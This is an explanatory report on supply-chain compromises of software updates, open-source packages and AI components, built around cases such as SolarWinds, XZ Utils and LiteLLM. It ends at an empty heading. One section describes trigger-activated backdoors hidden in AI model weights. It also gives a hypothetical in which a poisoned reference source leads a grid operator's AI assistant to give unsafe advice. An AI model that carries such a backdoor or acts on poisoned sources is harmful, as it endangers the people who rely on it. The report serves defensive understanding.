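# Supply-chain compromise of deployed AI and automated systems: precedents and the difficulty of auditing components

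## How one supplier comes to reach many devices

A supply-chain compromise is tampering with a product through something its maker or user obtains from someone else, such as a chip, a piece of software, a trained AI model or an online service. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines it slightly more narrowly, as manipulation of products, or of the means of delivering them, before the end consumer receives them. Manufacturers assemble connected machines largely from bought parts, and many buy the same ones, so whoever controls a common part may control every machine that contains it.

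Here, a component is any part that a maker gets from outside, whether hardware, software, an AI model or a cloud service. A fleet is a group of deployed devices or AI systems that share a component, a supplier or a control service.

### The chain behind a delivery robot

Sidewalk delivery robots are a convenient example because they use nearly every kind of component and are already widely deployed. Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*, put one American operator's fleet at roughly 2,050 robots at the end of March 2026, with operations in 44 cities.

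The lowest layer of a delivery robot is its chips, which include a main processor, memory, camera sensors, a modem and motor controllers. Many come with their own firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, and the robot's maker often did not write it. An operating system runs above the firmware, along with many libraries, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as networking or decoding video. Many libraries are open source, so anyone may read and reuse them. An AI model turns camera images into judgments about kerbs and pedestrians. Outside the robot, an update server sends it new software, and a cloud control service lets the operator assign deliveries, watch the fleet and, in some designs, steer a robot remotely.

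Serve Robotics' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the operator's quarterly report to US regulators, describes a platform of this sort, which combines the company's own hardware, AI, computer vision and cloud-based fleet management. It also warns investors that the company relies substantially on suppliers for parts and manufacturing, and that the robots' software includes third-party components. These warnings are not evidence of tampering, since listed companies routinely publish them and dependence on suppliers is normal in this business.

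An attacker who controls a camera's firmware controls the camera, but whether they can also reach the brakes depends on how well the maker has isolated the two. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that an attacker who finds one vulnerable component can compromise the entire device. This is too strong as a general rule, but it is close to true for the update server and the control service, because their purpose is to change or command the whole machine.

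### Update channels and code signing

An over-the-air update is new software sent to a device over a network, so a maker can repair two thousand robots without sending out a technician. The update can also replace the program that controls when a robot brakes, what its cameras record or what it reports to its owner. In many designs, it can replace the program that checks the next update. Makers can limit updates to maps, say, or a single application, but an update channel broad enough to fix any software fault also allows a single release to introduce one across the whole fleet.

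Code signing is the main guard on this channel. It works in a few steps:

1. A build system, meaning the machines and programs that turn source code into the software that ships, produces a binary, which is the form a machine runs and people cannot easily read.
2. The supplier computes a short digest of the binary and signs it with a secret key.
3. The robot, which holds the matching public key, computes the digest of the file it has received and checks it against the signature.
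4. If the two disagree, the robot refuses the file.

Changing even one character of the file changes its digest, so an intruder on the network cannot substitute another file as long as the device's checks work. Unit 42 describes a March 2020 flaw in OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, that let attackers impersonate the project's download server and make devices fetch malicious updates. The flaw affected routers from several manufacturers because they all ran OpenWrt.

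A valid signature proves that someone with access to the supplier's key approved this exact file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless or that the approver understood everything in it. An attacker inside the build system can add code before the signing step, and the supplier will sign it in good faith, as happened at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. The signer may also be someone other than the supplier. In Operation ShadowHammer, Unit 42 notes, attackers used genuine certificates from the computer maker ASUS to sign software that installed backdoors, hidden functions that give someone access or control the owner did not agree to.

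Defenders often assume that vendor-approved software is harmless. MITRE's entry suggests monitoring rules for industrial systems that look for updates behaving oddly, for example by starting undocumented services. To reduce false alarms, the same rules have operators suppress alerts on vendor-signed software. Another rule compares a device's firmware with the vendor's published digest. This catches tampering in transit or on the device, but not tampering that took place before the vendor computed the digest, because the firmware will still match.

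### Flaw, tampering and misuse

Public discussion tends to run together three situations that put a fleet at risk through a supplier.

A shared component may contain an accidental flaw that the supplier would remove if it knew about it. The flaw does no harm until someone discovers it and finds a way to reach the devices. Unit 42 calls this a supply-chain vulnerability and distinguishes it from a supply-chain attack.

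An outsider may instead tamper with the component by breaking into the supplier's build system or replacing the file on its download page. In that case the supplier is also a victim. The attacker does not have to find each device, because the supplier's normal distribution delivers the altered component.

The supplier may also misuse its legitimate access. It might hide a function in its own product, or use the control service to send a command the owners never agreed to. There is no break-in or stolen key to detect, and the signature is genuine. An insider at the supplier, or a government with power over it, could cause the same result.

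Better programming reduces accidental flaws, and a well-guarded build system keeps outsiders out, but neither does much against a supplier that chooses to compromise its own product. It can be hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. A fixed password left in a product may be a technician's forgotten shortcut or a deliberate backdoor, and the binary can look the same in both cases. Investigators then need evidence about people, such as who added the password and who later used it.

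### Ripple20

The best-documented example of one component reaching many devices involves accidental flaws. Treck, a small company in Cincinnati, sells a TCP/IP stack, the software a device uses to send and receive data over the internet. In June 2020 the Jerusalem security firm JSOF disclosed 19 flaws in it under the name Ripple20. CyberScoop's *‘Ripple’ effect* reports that at least two of them could let an attacker take over a device remotely, and that Treck's code was in products ranging from HP printers to Baxter's medical devices.

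The library spread by several routes. CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that customers could compile it from source, license it for modification and reuse, or link it into their own programs. Some built new products on it. Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for embedded devices, told CERT/CC that it had based its own network stack on Treck's. HP inherited flaws through Intel. SC Media's *Ripple20 bugs in scores of IoT devices reveal third-party code dangers* reports that Treck developed the stack in the 1990s with a Japanese company, Elmic Systems, and that after the two parted, each maintained its own version under its own name. Acquisitions and rebranding spread the library further. JSOF's chief executive, Shlomi Oberman, told SC Media that many affected manufacturers had bought from one of Treck's customers and had never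 been customers of Treck themselves.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory, *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)*, lists seven other names for the stack, including Kasago, Quadnet and GHNET v2. A device maker could therefore search its purchase records for "Treck", find nothing, and still be shipping the code. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, observed in *Vulnerability Spotlight 3* that a product's end user might not even know of the exposure. Forescout, a security company that helped trace the stack, pointed to the lack of any public bill of materials (a list of components) for connected devices.

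Nobody had a register of affected vendors or devices to count from, so estimates of Ripple20's reach varied widely. Forescout first counted some 30 possibly affected vendors, then more than 50 by August 2020. Dark Reading's *'Ripple20' Bugs Plague Enterprise, Industrial & Medical IoT Devices* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security gave JSOF a list of 70 to 80 candidates. CyberScoop reported tens of millions of affected devices, while SC Media reported hundreds of millions.

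Treck issued a fix at the end of March 2020, before the disclosure. Getting it into products was harder, and identifying those products alone took years. In August 2021, Pepperl+Fuchs' *VDE-2021-028* (2021) reported that some of its industrial distance sensors were affected because they used a Digi International component containing Treck's code. An attack could make the sensors drop their connections or disappear from the network. CISA added another manufacturer, IDEC, in September 2024, more than four years after its first notice. Some devices will never get the fix, because the library sits on a separate physical part or the part's maker has closed. Routine changes had removed one of the most severe flaws from Treck's own code in 2009, but devices with older versions still carried it.

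All this is much stronger evidence of reach than of damage. CISA's advisory records no known public exploitation of the flaws, and a test by the security company Finite State suggests that the initial alarm was exaggerated. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Critchley and Latonick (2020) ran 20 firmware images from five vendors on simulated hardware and tried the two flaws that were supposed to allow remote takeover. They could take over only the device models that JSOF had tested. On other models, the attacks caused a crash, leaked information or had no effect. Most of the firmware contained an extra check that blocked the worst outcome of one flaw, and the other flaw depended on an optional feature that only two of the 20 images had.

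Twenty images are a small sample and hardly a random one, and Finite State sells firmware analysis. Still, the finding is plausible, because CERT/CC had also said that the impact would vary with the options each manufacturer chose. Knowing that a product contains a component is therefore not enough to tell what the component can do there. Critchley and Latonick report that manufacturers patched devices that did not need it, and that some rushed patches introduced new flaws.

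### The arithmetic of sharing

Sharing a supplier matters even when it does not make any single device less safe. Suppose an operator has 10,000 robots, each with a 1% chance of compromise in some period.

If each of the 10,000 robots independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the expected number of compromised robots is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and the actual number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. The probability that all of them are compromised is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000, which is impossible for practical purposes.

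Suppose instead that all 10,000 robots depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of being compromised, and that compromising it compromises every robot. The expected number of compromised robots is still 100, since 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, but the actual number will be either zero, with 99% probability, or all 10,000, with 1% probability.

| Arrangement | Expected losses | Chance of no loss | Chance of losing all 10,000 |
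|---|---|---|---|
| Independent robots | 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| One shared supplier | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Two independent suppliers, 5,000 robots each | 100 | 98.01% | 0.01% |

These arrangements have the same average loss, but the difference between them would matter to a city with 10,000 machines on its pavements. In the two-supplier row, total loss is a hundred times less likely than with one supplier, while the chance of losing at least half the fleet rises from 1% to 1.99%.

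The 1% figure is invented, and both extremes are idealised. Real robots are never wholly independent, and a shared component need not fail the same way everywhere. In the Ripple20 case, devices ran different versions of the Treck library, with different options and on different processors, and this variety protected some of them. A single operator's fleet varies much less. Its robots probably run the same release from the same update server, so the one-supplier row fits them better than it fits the world's printers.

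The calculation also leaves out the number of shared components. If a robot depends on 20 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise, and any one would let an attacker take over the fleet, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Few components give an attacker that much control, so identifying those that do is more useful to an operator than counting suppliers.

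### What AI adds to the chain

Engineers cannot inspect an AI model as they inspect code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones. A programmer can read a script and infer what it will do, but reading a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, does not reveal how the model will behave. A backdoor in the weights could stay inactive until a particular condition, called a trigger, occurred, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include that condition.

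Digests are less useful here too. A matching digest still confirms that the robot received the file the supplier published. For ordinary software, a buyer can sometimes also use a reproducible build, which means compiling the same source in the same specified way and checking that the binary is identical. Training generally does not repeat bit for bit, so Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a digest cannot show whether the training procedure the supplier describes produced the file.

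Training data is another link in the supply chain. Developers collect it from web crawls, commercial feeds and their own deployed machines, and any of these sources can change without notice. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, from which many other systems are derived. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all of these derived systems. JSOF had much the same difficulty with the customers of Treck's customers.

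The list gets so long because many models are derived from other models. A robot maker might take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and fine-tune it by training it further on pictures of pavements. It might also merge the model with another, or compress it to fit a small processor. Each step creates a new file with a new digest and perhaps a new name. A model can be derived from several others made by different organisations, and existing systems for recording where software came from cannot properly represent those relationships.

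If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the robot maker has no model file, and the supplier can change the model's behaviour without sending anyone an update. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They say there was no public changelog and no earlier version to return to. Nobody alleges tampering, but a customer would have had just as little information if someone had tampered with the model.

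A large amount of conventional software also surrounds the model. For a reference system of 48 open-source projects, Cesarano and Monperrus counted 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing the dependencies of those dependencies gave 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. These counts measure exposure, not known flaws. A robot would carry only a fraction of this code, since much of it serves training and cloud operation. But compromised code on the training machines or in the cloud service can still affect the robot through what those systems send it.

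Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, include all of this in the AI supply chain, along with hardware, cloud providers, update channels and the documents a model uses while it works. They argue that compromising this chain can create "common-mode risk" across otherwise unrelated organisations. In their hypothetical example, an electricity-grid operator has an AI assistant that looks things up in manuals and vendor notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action to staff who are short of time. The attacker does not need to change the assistant's supplier-signed code or weights, and other utilities whose assistants use the same source would be exposed to the same bad advice.

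## Attacks through hijacked software updates

The Treck flaws left many devices open to attack, but there is no public record of anyone exploiting them. Attackers have, however, repeatedly exploited suppliers' update systems. In most of the cases that follow, customers received malware (malicious software) through the channel meant to maintain their machines.

### SolarWinds

IT departments use SolarWinds' Orion program to monitor all the servers, firewalls and printers on a network from one screen, so it connects to nearly every device there. The security news site Krebs on Security (2020) reported, based on a regulatory filing, that about 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion.

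SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* traces the attackers' surveillance of the company's development and email systems to at least nine months before October 2019, when they first tested whether they could get their own code into an Orion release. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who examined the tampered software for SolarWinds, says in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that the test code only checked which type of processor the computer had. It appeared in a published version, which showed that the method worked. In February 2020 the attackers returned with a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, and Orion releases from March to June carried it to customers.

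The attackers' tool sat on SolarWinds' build system and swapped in a malicious file while Orion was compiling. It did not change the source code that SolarWinds' programmers wrote and reviewed, so an audit of the source would have found nothing. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims With SUNBURST Backdoor* (2020) gives 24 March 2020 as the signing date of one tampered file. The signature was SolarWinds' own, so every customer's signature check correctly passed. The company has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way.

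After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, so a customer who tried the release on a test machine for a week would have seen normal behaviour. The backdoor then looked for security tools, disguised its messages as Orion's routine usage reports, and sent the attackers a short profile of the network it was in. The attackers used the profile to decide whether to continue the attack.

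Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version of SolarWinds' software, and the company complains that journalists reported this as the number hacked. Some of those customers never installed it, and others installed it on a server without internet access, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds used a sample of DNS data, the records of computers looking up internet addresses, to estimate that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers.

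Official counts grew as the investigation went on. On 5 January 2021, CISA, the FBI and two intelligence bodies reported in their *Joint Statement* (2021) that they had so far counted fewer than ten federal agencies with follow-on intrusions. By mid-February, the White House had counted at least nine agencies and about 100 companies, according to Fox (2021) in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. In April, SolarWinds' chief executive told NPR that the total was about 100 companies and about a dozen agencies. The victims included Microsoft, the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA itself.

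SolarWinds's estimate of fewer than 100 customers is slightly below the officials' count of nine agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure and was extrapolating from a sample, while the officials may have included victims whom the same group had reached by another route. Both counts come to around 0.6% of recipients.

The attackers chose to stop at 0.6%, and such an attack can reach further. FireEye found that the backdoor could run programs, disable system services and reboot the machine, and it could have done so for many customers whom the attackers left alone. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that potential access "far exceeded the number of known compromises", as HSToday reported. US agencies judged that the purpose was to gather intelligence. Spies have good reason to ignore most recipients, because each further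 intrusion risks detection, but an attacker who wanted to shut down 18,000 networks would not have that reason to hold back.

#### How investigators missed it and then found it

In late May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed a server with a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet. It called in Microsoft and Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response arm, and asked SolarWinds for help. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion, and SolarWinds' engineers looked for one but found none. Contact lapsed in July, and a month later the department bought the product. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) relays this account from the magazine *Wired*. The episode illustrates how easily people mistake tampering for an accidental flaw. The engineers were probably right that their code had no relevant vulnerability.

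Two security companies also came close to discovering the attack. In July, Volexity traced suspicious activity at a client to what might have been a bad SolarWinds update. It cleaned up the client's network but thought the evidence was too weak to report. In the autumn, Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion and investigated it with SolarWinds, but neither company could identify a supply-chain attack, and they closed the case.

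FireEye discovered the malicious code because the attackers had broken into its own systems. In November 2020, its security staff noticed that an employee appeared to have two phones registered for logging in. They called him and learned that the second phone was not his. Over the following weeks, the company found that the intruders had stolen the tools it uses to test its clients' defences. It traced the break-in to Orion and reverse-engineered the binary to find the malicious code. It disclosed the compromise publicly on 13 December.

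Time to discovery is how long a compromise was in use before anyone noticed it. For SolarWinds, it was nearly nine months from the signature of 24 March to the disclosure, or about two months if the Justice Department's unexplained traffic counts as discovery. The government's monitoring system, Einstein, missed the compromise because it recognised only known threats and did not scan software updates.

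SolarWinds could not establish how the attackers first got in, and lists three possibilities, including an unknown flaw in another company's product and a deceptive email. Meyers told NPR that the attackers could have reconfigured their code for any number of other software products. SolarWinds searched more than 70 of its own products and found no sign of the code, but this does not rule out its presence in other companies' products. The US government blames Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, and *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the federal auditor GAO, repeats that attribution. Russia denies involvement.

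### M.E.Doc, ASUS and 3CX

In June 2017, three years before SolarWinds, attackers distributed the destructive malware NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms in the country use to file their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware but left victims no practical way to recover their files. NPR attributes the attack to the Russian military and reports that it paralysed multinational companies and permanently locked people out of tens of thousands of computers.

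NotPetya also spread by itself from one machine to the next inside a company's network, so a firm could lose computers that had never run M.E.Doc. The number of update recipients, for which there is no good public figure, is therefore a poor measure of the damage. The attack was easy to notice because infected computers displayed a ransom demand. The backdoor had drawn no public attention before then, although researchers later found it in M.E.Doc updates going back to April, roughly ten weeks before the destruction.

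According to Eclypsium's *ShadowHammer and the Firmware Supply Chain*, attackers broke into the servers behind Live Update, the tool that updates ASUS computers, and sent malware to hundreds of thousands of machines. The files came from ASUS's web addresses through its own update tool and carried its signature. The attackers appeared to be targeting only about 600 computers. The malware checked the address of each computer's network card against a built-in list and did nothing more if the address was not on it.

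Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a trigger like this. If 500,000 computers received the update, about one in 830 was a target, and a tester who ran the update on 100 of them chosen at random would have had only an 11% chance of including a target. Reading the binary was more promising because it contained the list of targets. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the malware in January 2019, about seven months after the first tampered update went out.

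Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, adds that Live Update also installs firmware, which most security software cannot inspect. Nobody had reported a malicious firmware update in this attack when Eclypsium raised the possibility, so it remains a conjecture. If there had been one, the factory reset ASUS recommended would not have removed it.

Attackers still target this narrowly. In 2026 they altered the official installers of DAEMON Tools, a program for handling disk images. These were first-time downloads rather than updates, but they too carried the supplier's valid signature, and the tampering began no later than 8 April, according to SC Media's *DAEMON Tools installers compromised in new supply chain attack*. Kaspersky found victims in more than 100 countries but saw the attackers send further malware to only a dozen machines.

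The 2023 compromise of 3CX, which makes office phone software, matters to anyone who plans to audit suppliers one at a time, because the attackers got in through another company's product. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) ranks this attack by a North Korean group with SolarWinds as one of the events that shaped the security industry's understanding of such compromises. In March 2023, customers received a 3CX desktop application that contained malware but had a valid signature. A 3CX employee had earlier installed X_TRADER, a financial trading program from Trading Technologies, on a personal computer. The attackers had tampered with that program too, and they used it to steal the employee's 3CX login details and eventually reach the company's build systems.

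A trading program on one person's own computer would have been very unlikely to appear in a review of 3CX's suppliers, and even less likely to appear in a review by 3CX's customers. There is no firm public count of customers who installed the tampered application. Researchers reported the attackers' next-stage malware on fewer than ten machines, at cryptocurrency companies. Discovery took only weeks this time, because security software on customers' computers flagged the application's behavior, though some of those customers first took the warnings for false alarms.

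### AOMEI and cPGuard

Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered configuration files on the update servers of AOMEI, a company registered in Hong Kong that makes a backup program for Windows. Each time, they restored the originals after five to ten minutes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes this as the first supply-chain compromise the group had seen in which each change lasted so briefly.

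Inspecting the server is unlikely to reveal an attack this brief. An auditor who fetched the files once an hour would have a one in six chance of catching malicious files that were available for ten minutes. With one check a day, the chance falls to one in 144.

Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026) explain in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that the attackers used the channel through which AOMEI sends promotional pop-ups. The attackers exploited no programming error in the backup software. The program checked the digest of each package it downloaded, but it read the expected digest from the same configuration file that gave the package's location, and nothing authenticated that file. Anyone who changed the file could therefore supply both the malware and a matching digest.

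On 28 May, the backup program on two ManageEngine customers' machines installed a remote-control tool. The customers were in different countries and had no supplier in common. By the time one of them reported this to ManageEngine on 7 June, the malware had deleted itself, and VirusTotal, a widely used malware database, had no record of its hash. The only evidence left was the records from ManageEngine's monitoring software, which was running on both machines. Santharam and colleagues, who work for ManageEngine, reconstructed the attack from those records.

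AOMEI's response added to the delay. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that ManageEngine warned the company in June and that, according to ManageEngine, AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit. That was a reasonable first guess for a company that looked at its server and saw the correct files. AOMEI says it fixed some potential weaknesses but could not find the cause. The attackers struck at least twice more. In July ManageEngine supplied the exact time of a tampering, and AOMEI found traces in its server logs only after that.

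By 20 October, AOMEI had not identified or notified the infected customers. Google had found and warned victims in almost a dozen countries, but it thinks there were more, and that the attackers were probably active during other periods it did not observe. Google and ManageEngine both warn that repairing the server does not remove the malware from computers already infected.

A cruder attack two weeks later targeted cPGuard, a security package for Linux web servers that runs with root access, the highest level of privilege. According to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), an attacker used stolen credentials on 2 November to enter the company's update distribution system and published a malicious script as a series of new versions. The script installed a backdoor and copied password hashes and other sensitive files to OPSSHIELD's licensing server for the attacker to collect.

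About 2,950 servers installed the poisoned cPGuard update. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that this happened over a little more than 70 minutes, whereas OPSSHIELD first said only that it had detected the attack within 12 hours. Both can be true, but the sample log in OPSSHIELD's advisory shows a server installing one affected version after another over ten hours, so the 70-minute figure should be treated with some caution. Heaton (2026), in *The tool guarding your web server let the attacker in*, cites the company's preliminary estimate that the attacker collected data from 32 servers. That number may be small more because the attack was discovered early than because the attacker selected servers carefully.

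The attacker began by ordering a free trial under a false name, and published the fake update about ten hours after first probing the company. OPSSHIELD takes this speed as a sign that AI tools have made such attacks faster and cheaper. That is plausible for late 2026, but the company's evidence is the speed itself. As of 4 November, it did not know how the attacker had obtained the key to the update storage.

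### What a list of incidents leaves out

| Supplier | Received the tampered software | Known further targets | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | no firm count | destruction was indiscriminate | about 10 weeks |
| ASUS, 2018–19 | hundreds of thousands of computers | about 600 on the list | about 7 months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | up to 18,000 customers | about 100 companies, at least 9 agencies | nearly 9 months |
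| 3CX, 2023 | no firm count | fewer than 10 machines | weeks |
| AOMEI, 2026 | unknown | victims in almost a dozen countries | 4 to 8 weeks |
| cPGuard, 2026 | about 2,950 servers | data of 32 servers collected | within 12 hours |

Incident reports are good evidence of how these attacks worked, because investigators had the altered files, or at least records of what the files did, and in several cases more than one organisation examined them. The reports are weaker evidence of how far the attacks spread, because the supplier usually knows who could have received an update but not who ran it. OPSSHIELD warns its customers that neither an incomplete log nor the absence of the malicious files after a clean-up shows that a server was not compromised.

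The reports cannot show how often updates are hijacked. *Breaking Trust*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, lists 115 software supply-chain attacks and vulnerability disclosures over roughly the decade to 2020. The figure covers more than hijacked updates, and it is best read as a minimum, because an attack is counted only if somebody notices it, traces it to the supplier and makes it public. The SolarWinds attack nearly met none of these conditions. The Justice Department noticed something but did not trace it, and Volexity suspected the update but did not share its suspicion. The attack might have stayed off the list for much longer if the attackers had not registered a phone at FireEye.

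This selection favours destructive attacks and those that hit a security company or a customer with good monitoring, which almost always get listed. It probably misses quiet attacks on a few small firms through a supplier that keeps no logs. It also includes few failed attacks, since a supplier that catches an intruder before the release goes out has little reason to announce it. The backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool, is a famous exception, which a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found before most systems had installed it. The table therefore doesn't show that checks before installation never work, because it would omit most cases where they did.

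The times to discovery in the last column of the table make defenders look quicker than they are, because they come only from attacks that have been found. Suppose ten tampered updates are released in the same month, and five take one month to find while the other five take ten years. A list compiled two years later would include only the first five, with an average time to discovery of one month. The true average is just over five years. Nobody knows how many real attacks have gone undiscovered for that long.

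## Attacks through open-source and AI software packages

Attackers usually have to break into a company's servers to tamper with a commercial update. Open-source software is easier to compromise because volunteers and small firms publish much of the code that others build on. Vanderlee and Carrera, writing for Google, report that most of the farthest-reaching supply-chain compromises Google tracked in 2025 and early 2026 came through code repositories, shared dependencies and developer tools. Tampering with a vendor's own source code or update system remained rare, and most of the known cases were espionage against a few chosen targets.

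### How a package reaches products whose makers never chose it

A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes for others to reuse. Python programmers get most of theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript programmers from a similar index, npm. A programmer lists the packages a project needs, and an installer fetches them, along with any packages those need in turn. This is how the 4,664 direct dependencies in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference AI system grew to 11,508 packages, most of which the system's builders had not picked.

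To publish a new version of a package, its maintainers need a credential, such as a password or an access token (a long string that lets a program log in). The index checks the credential and generally accepts whatever code comes with it. The installer takes the newest version available unless a project has pinned its dependencies, meaning it has fixed the exact versions it will accept. An attacker who steals one token can therefore put code on every machine that next installs the package without a pinned version.

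Small risks add up across packages, as they do across a robot's 20 shared components. If each of the 11,508 packages had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of at least one hijacking that year would be about 68%. Many hijackings would be too brief to matter to a given user, but a buyer who reviews only the direct dependencies leaves out most of the exposure.

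### XZ Utils

Many Linux systems include the compression tool XZ Utils, which one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change in October 2021 and followed it with more useful ones.

In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and someone using the name Dennis Ens soon joined in. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was an unpaid hobby. They kept pressing him to hand over the project. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people. By the end of June, Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan could change the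 source directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023.

Most of Jia Tan's early patches still look harmless, but one change to another project, libarchive, looks worse in retrospect. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) relays a report that in 2021 the same account replaced a safe function there with a less secure one, and that nobody noticed.

The backdoor came in February 2024, 28 months after the first patch, and it had two parts. Jia Tan hid most of the code in what looked like test data. A compression project needs sample files, some deliberately damaged, and reviewers cannot read these as they read source code. The second part was a script that built the hidden code into the program. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, points out that it was missing from the public source and appeared only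 in the release archive, the bundle that Linux distributors download and compile. Release archives often contain a few generated files that the source lacks, so an extra one did not look suspicious.

A reviewer who read all the public source would therefore have seen test files that no test used, and no code that ran them. The SolarWinds attackers also got around source review, but they had to hide from the company's own staff, whereas Jia Tan prepared the XZ release. Because the attacker had spent two years becoming the supplier, XZ is hard to classify as either tampering by an outsider or misuse by a supplier.

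The XZ backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote Linux servers. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, a compression tool, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified their copies to work with systemd, which manages a machine's services. The modified copies loaded a systemd library that depended on XZ, which brought XZ's code into the login server. The backdoor would have let anyone who could send the right hidden message run commands on the server without logging in. Arch Linux and NixOS had not made that modification, so the backdoor could not reach their login servers.

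Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that logins on a Debian test system used too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors in the XZ library. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the backdoor to the original release. He alerted distributors on 28 March and the public on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release.

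Others had seen the same memory errors since early March, and Jia Tan had published a false explanation along with a new version that fixed them. Jia Tan and at least one apparent accomplice were urging distributors to adopt the new version, which had reached mostly test versions of Debian and Fedora when Freund disclosed the backdoor. The attack might not have worked for long anyway, because on 5 March systemd's developers had accepted a change that, for unrelated reasons, removed the dependency on XZ. According to Schneier on Security, nobody has seen the code the attacker planned to run through the backdoor, so its purpose is unknown.

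### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Attackers can steal a maintainer's credentials much faster than they can earn them. LiteLLM, an open-source package, routes requests from a program to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other providers, so it usually holds the customer's keys for all of them. Attackers reached it in March 2026 through Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that thousands of projects run automatically to check their software for known flaws.

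Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* dates the start of the attack to late February, when an intruder stole a token from the build process of Trivy, Aqua's security scanner. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy tool to malicious code. Projects that requested an old, trusted version by its label got the attackers' code. The real scan then ran and gave normal results.

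A scanner needs broad read access to do its job, so a hijacked one is well placed to steal secrets. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain what went wrong there. Their build process did not pin its version of the Trivy scanner, and it ran every step in one shared environment that held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, even though it did not need them.

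On 24 March the attackers used the credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 13 minutes apart. They left the public source code unchanged. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from the rival developer Mozilla.ai, points out that an audit of only that source would have found nothing. Checking the digests did not help either. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) explains that the files matched the digests PyPI listed because the attackers had published both with a genuine credential.

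Comparing the package with its source would have exposed the difference. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists 20 earlier PyPI releases that the company later checked this way, and all of them matched. The check is fairly easy for Python packages, which are mostly readable code, but checking compiled software requires a reproducible build.

The discovery was another accident. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, was testing an add-on for a programming tool. The add-on depended on LiteLLM, which he had not chosen himself. A bug in the malware made his computer run out of memory, and he traced the problem to the new package. The attackers tried to bury his warning by posting 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds and using a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion.

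#### How long the malicious versions were available

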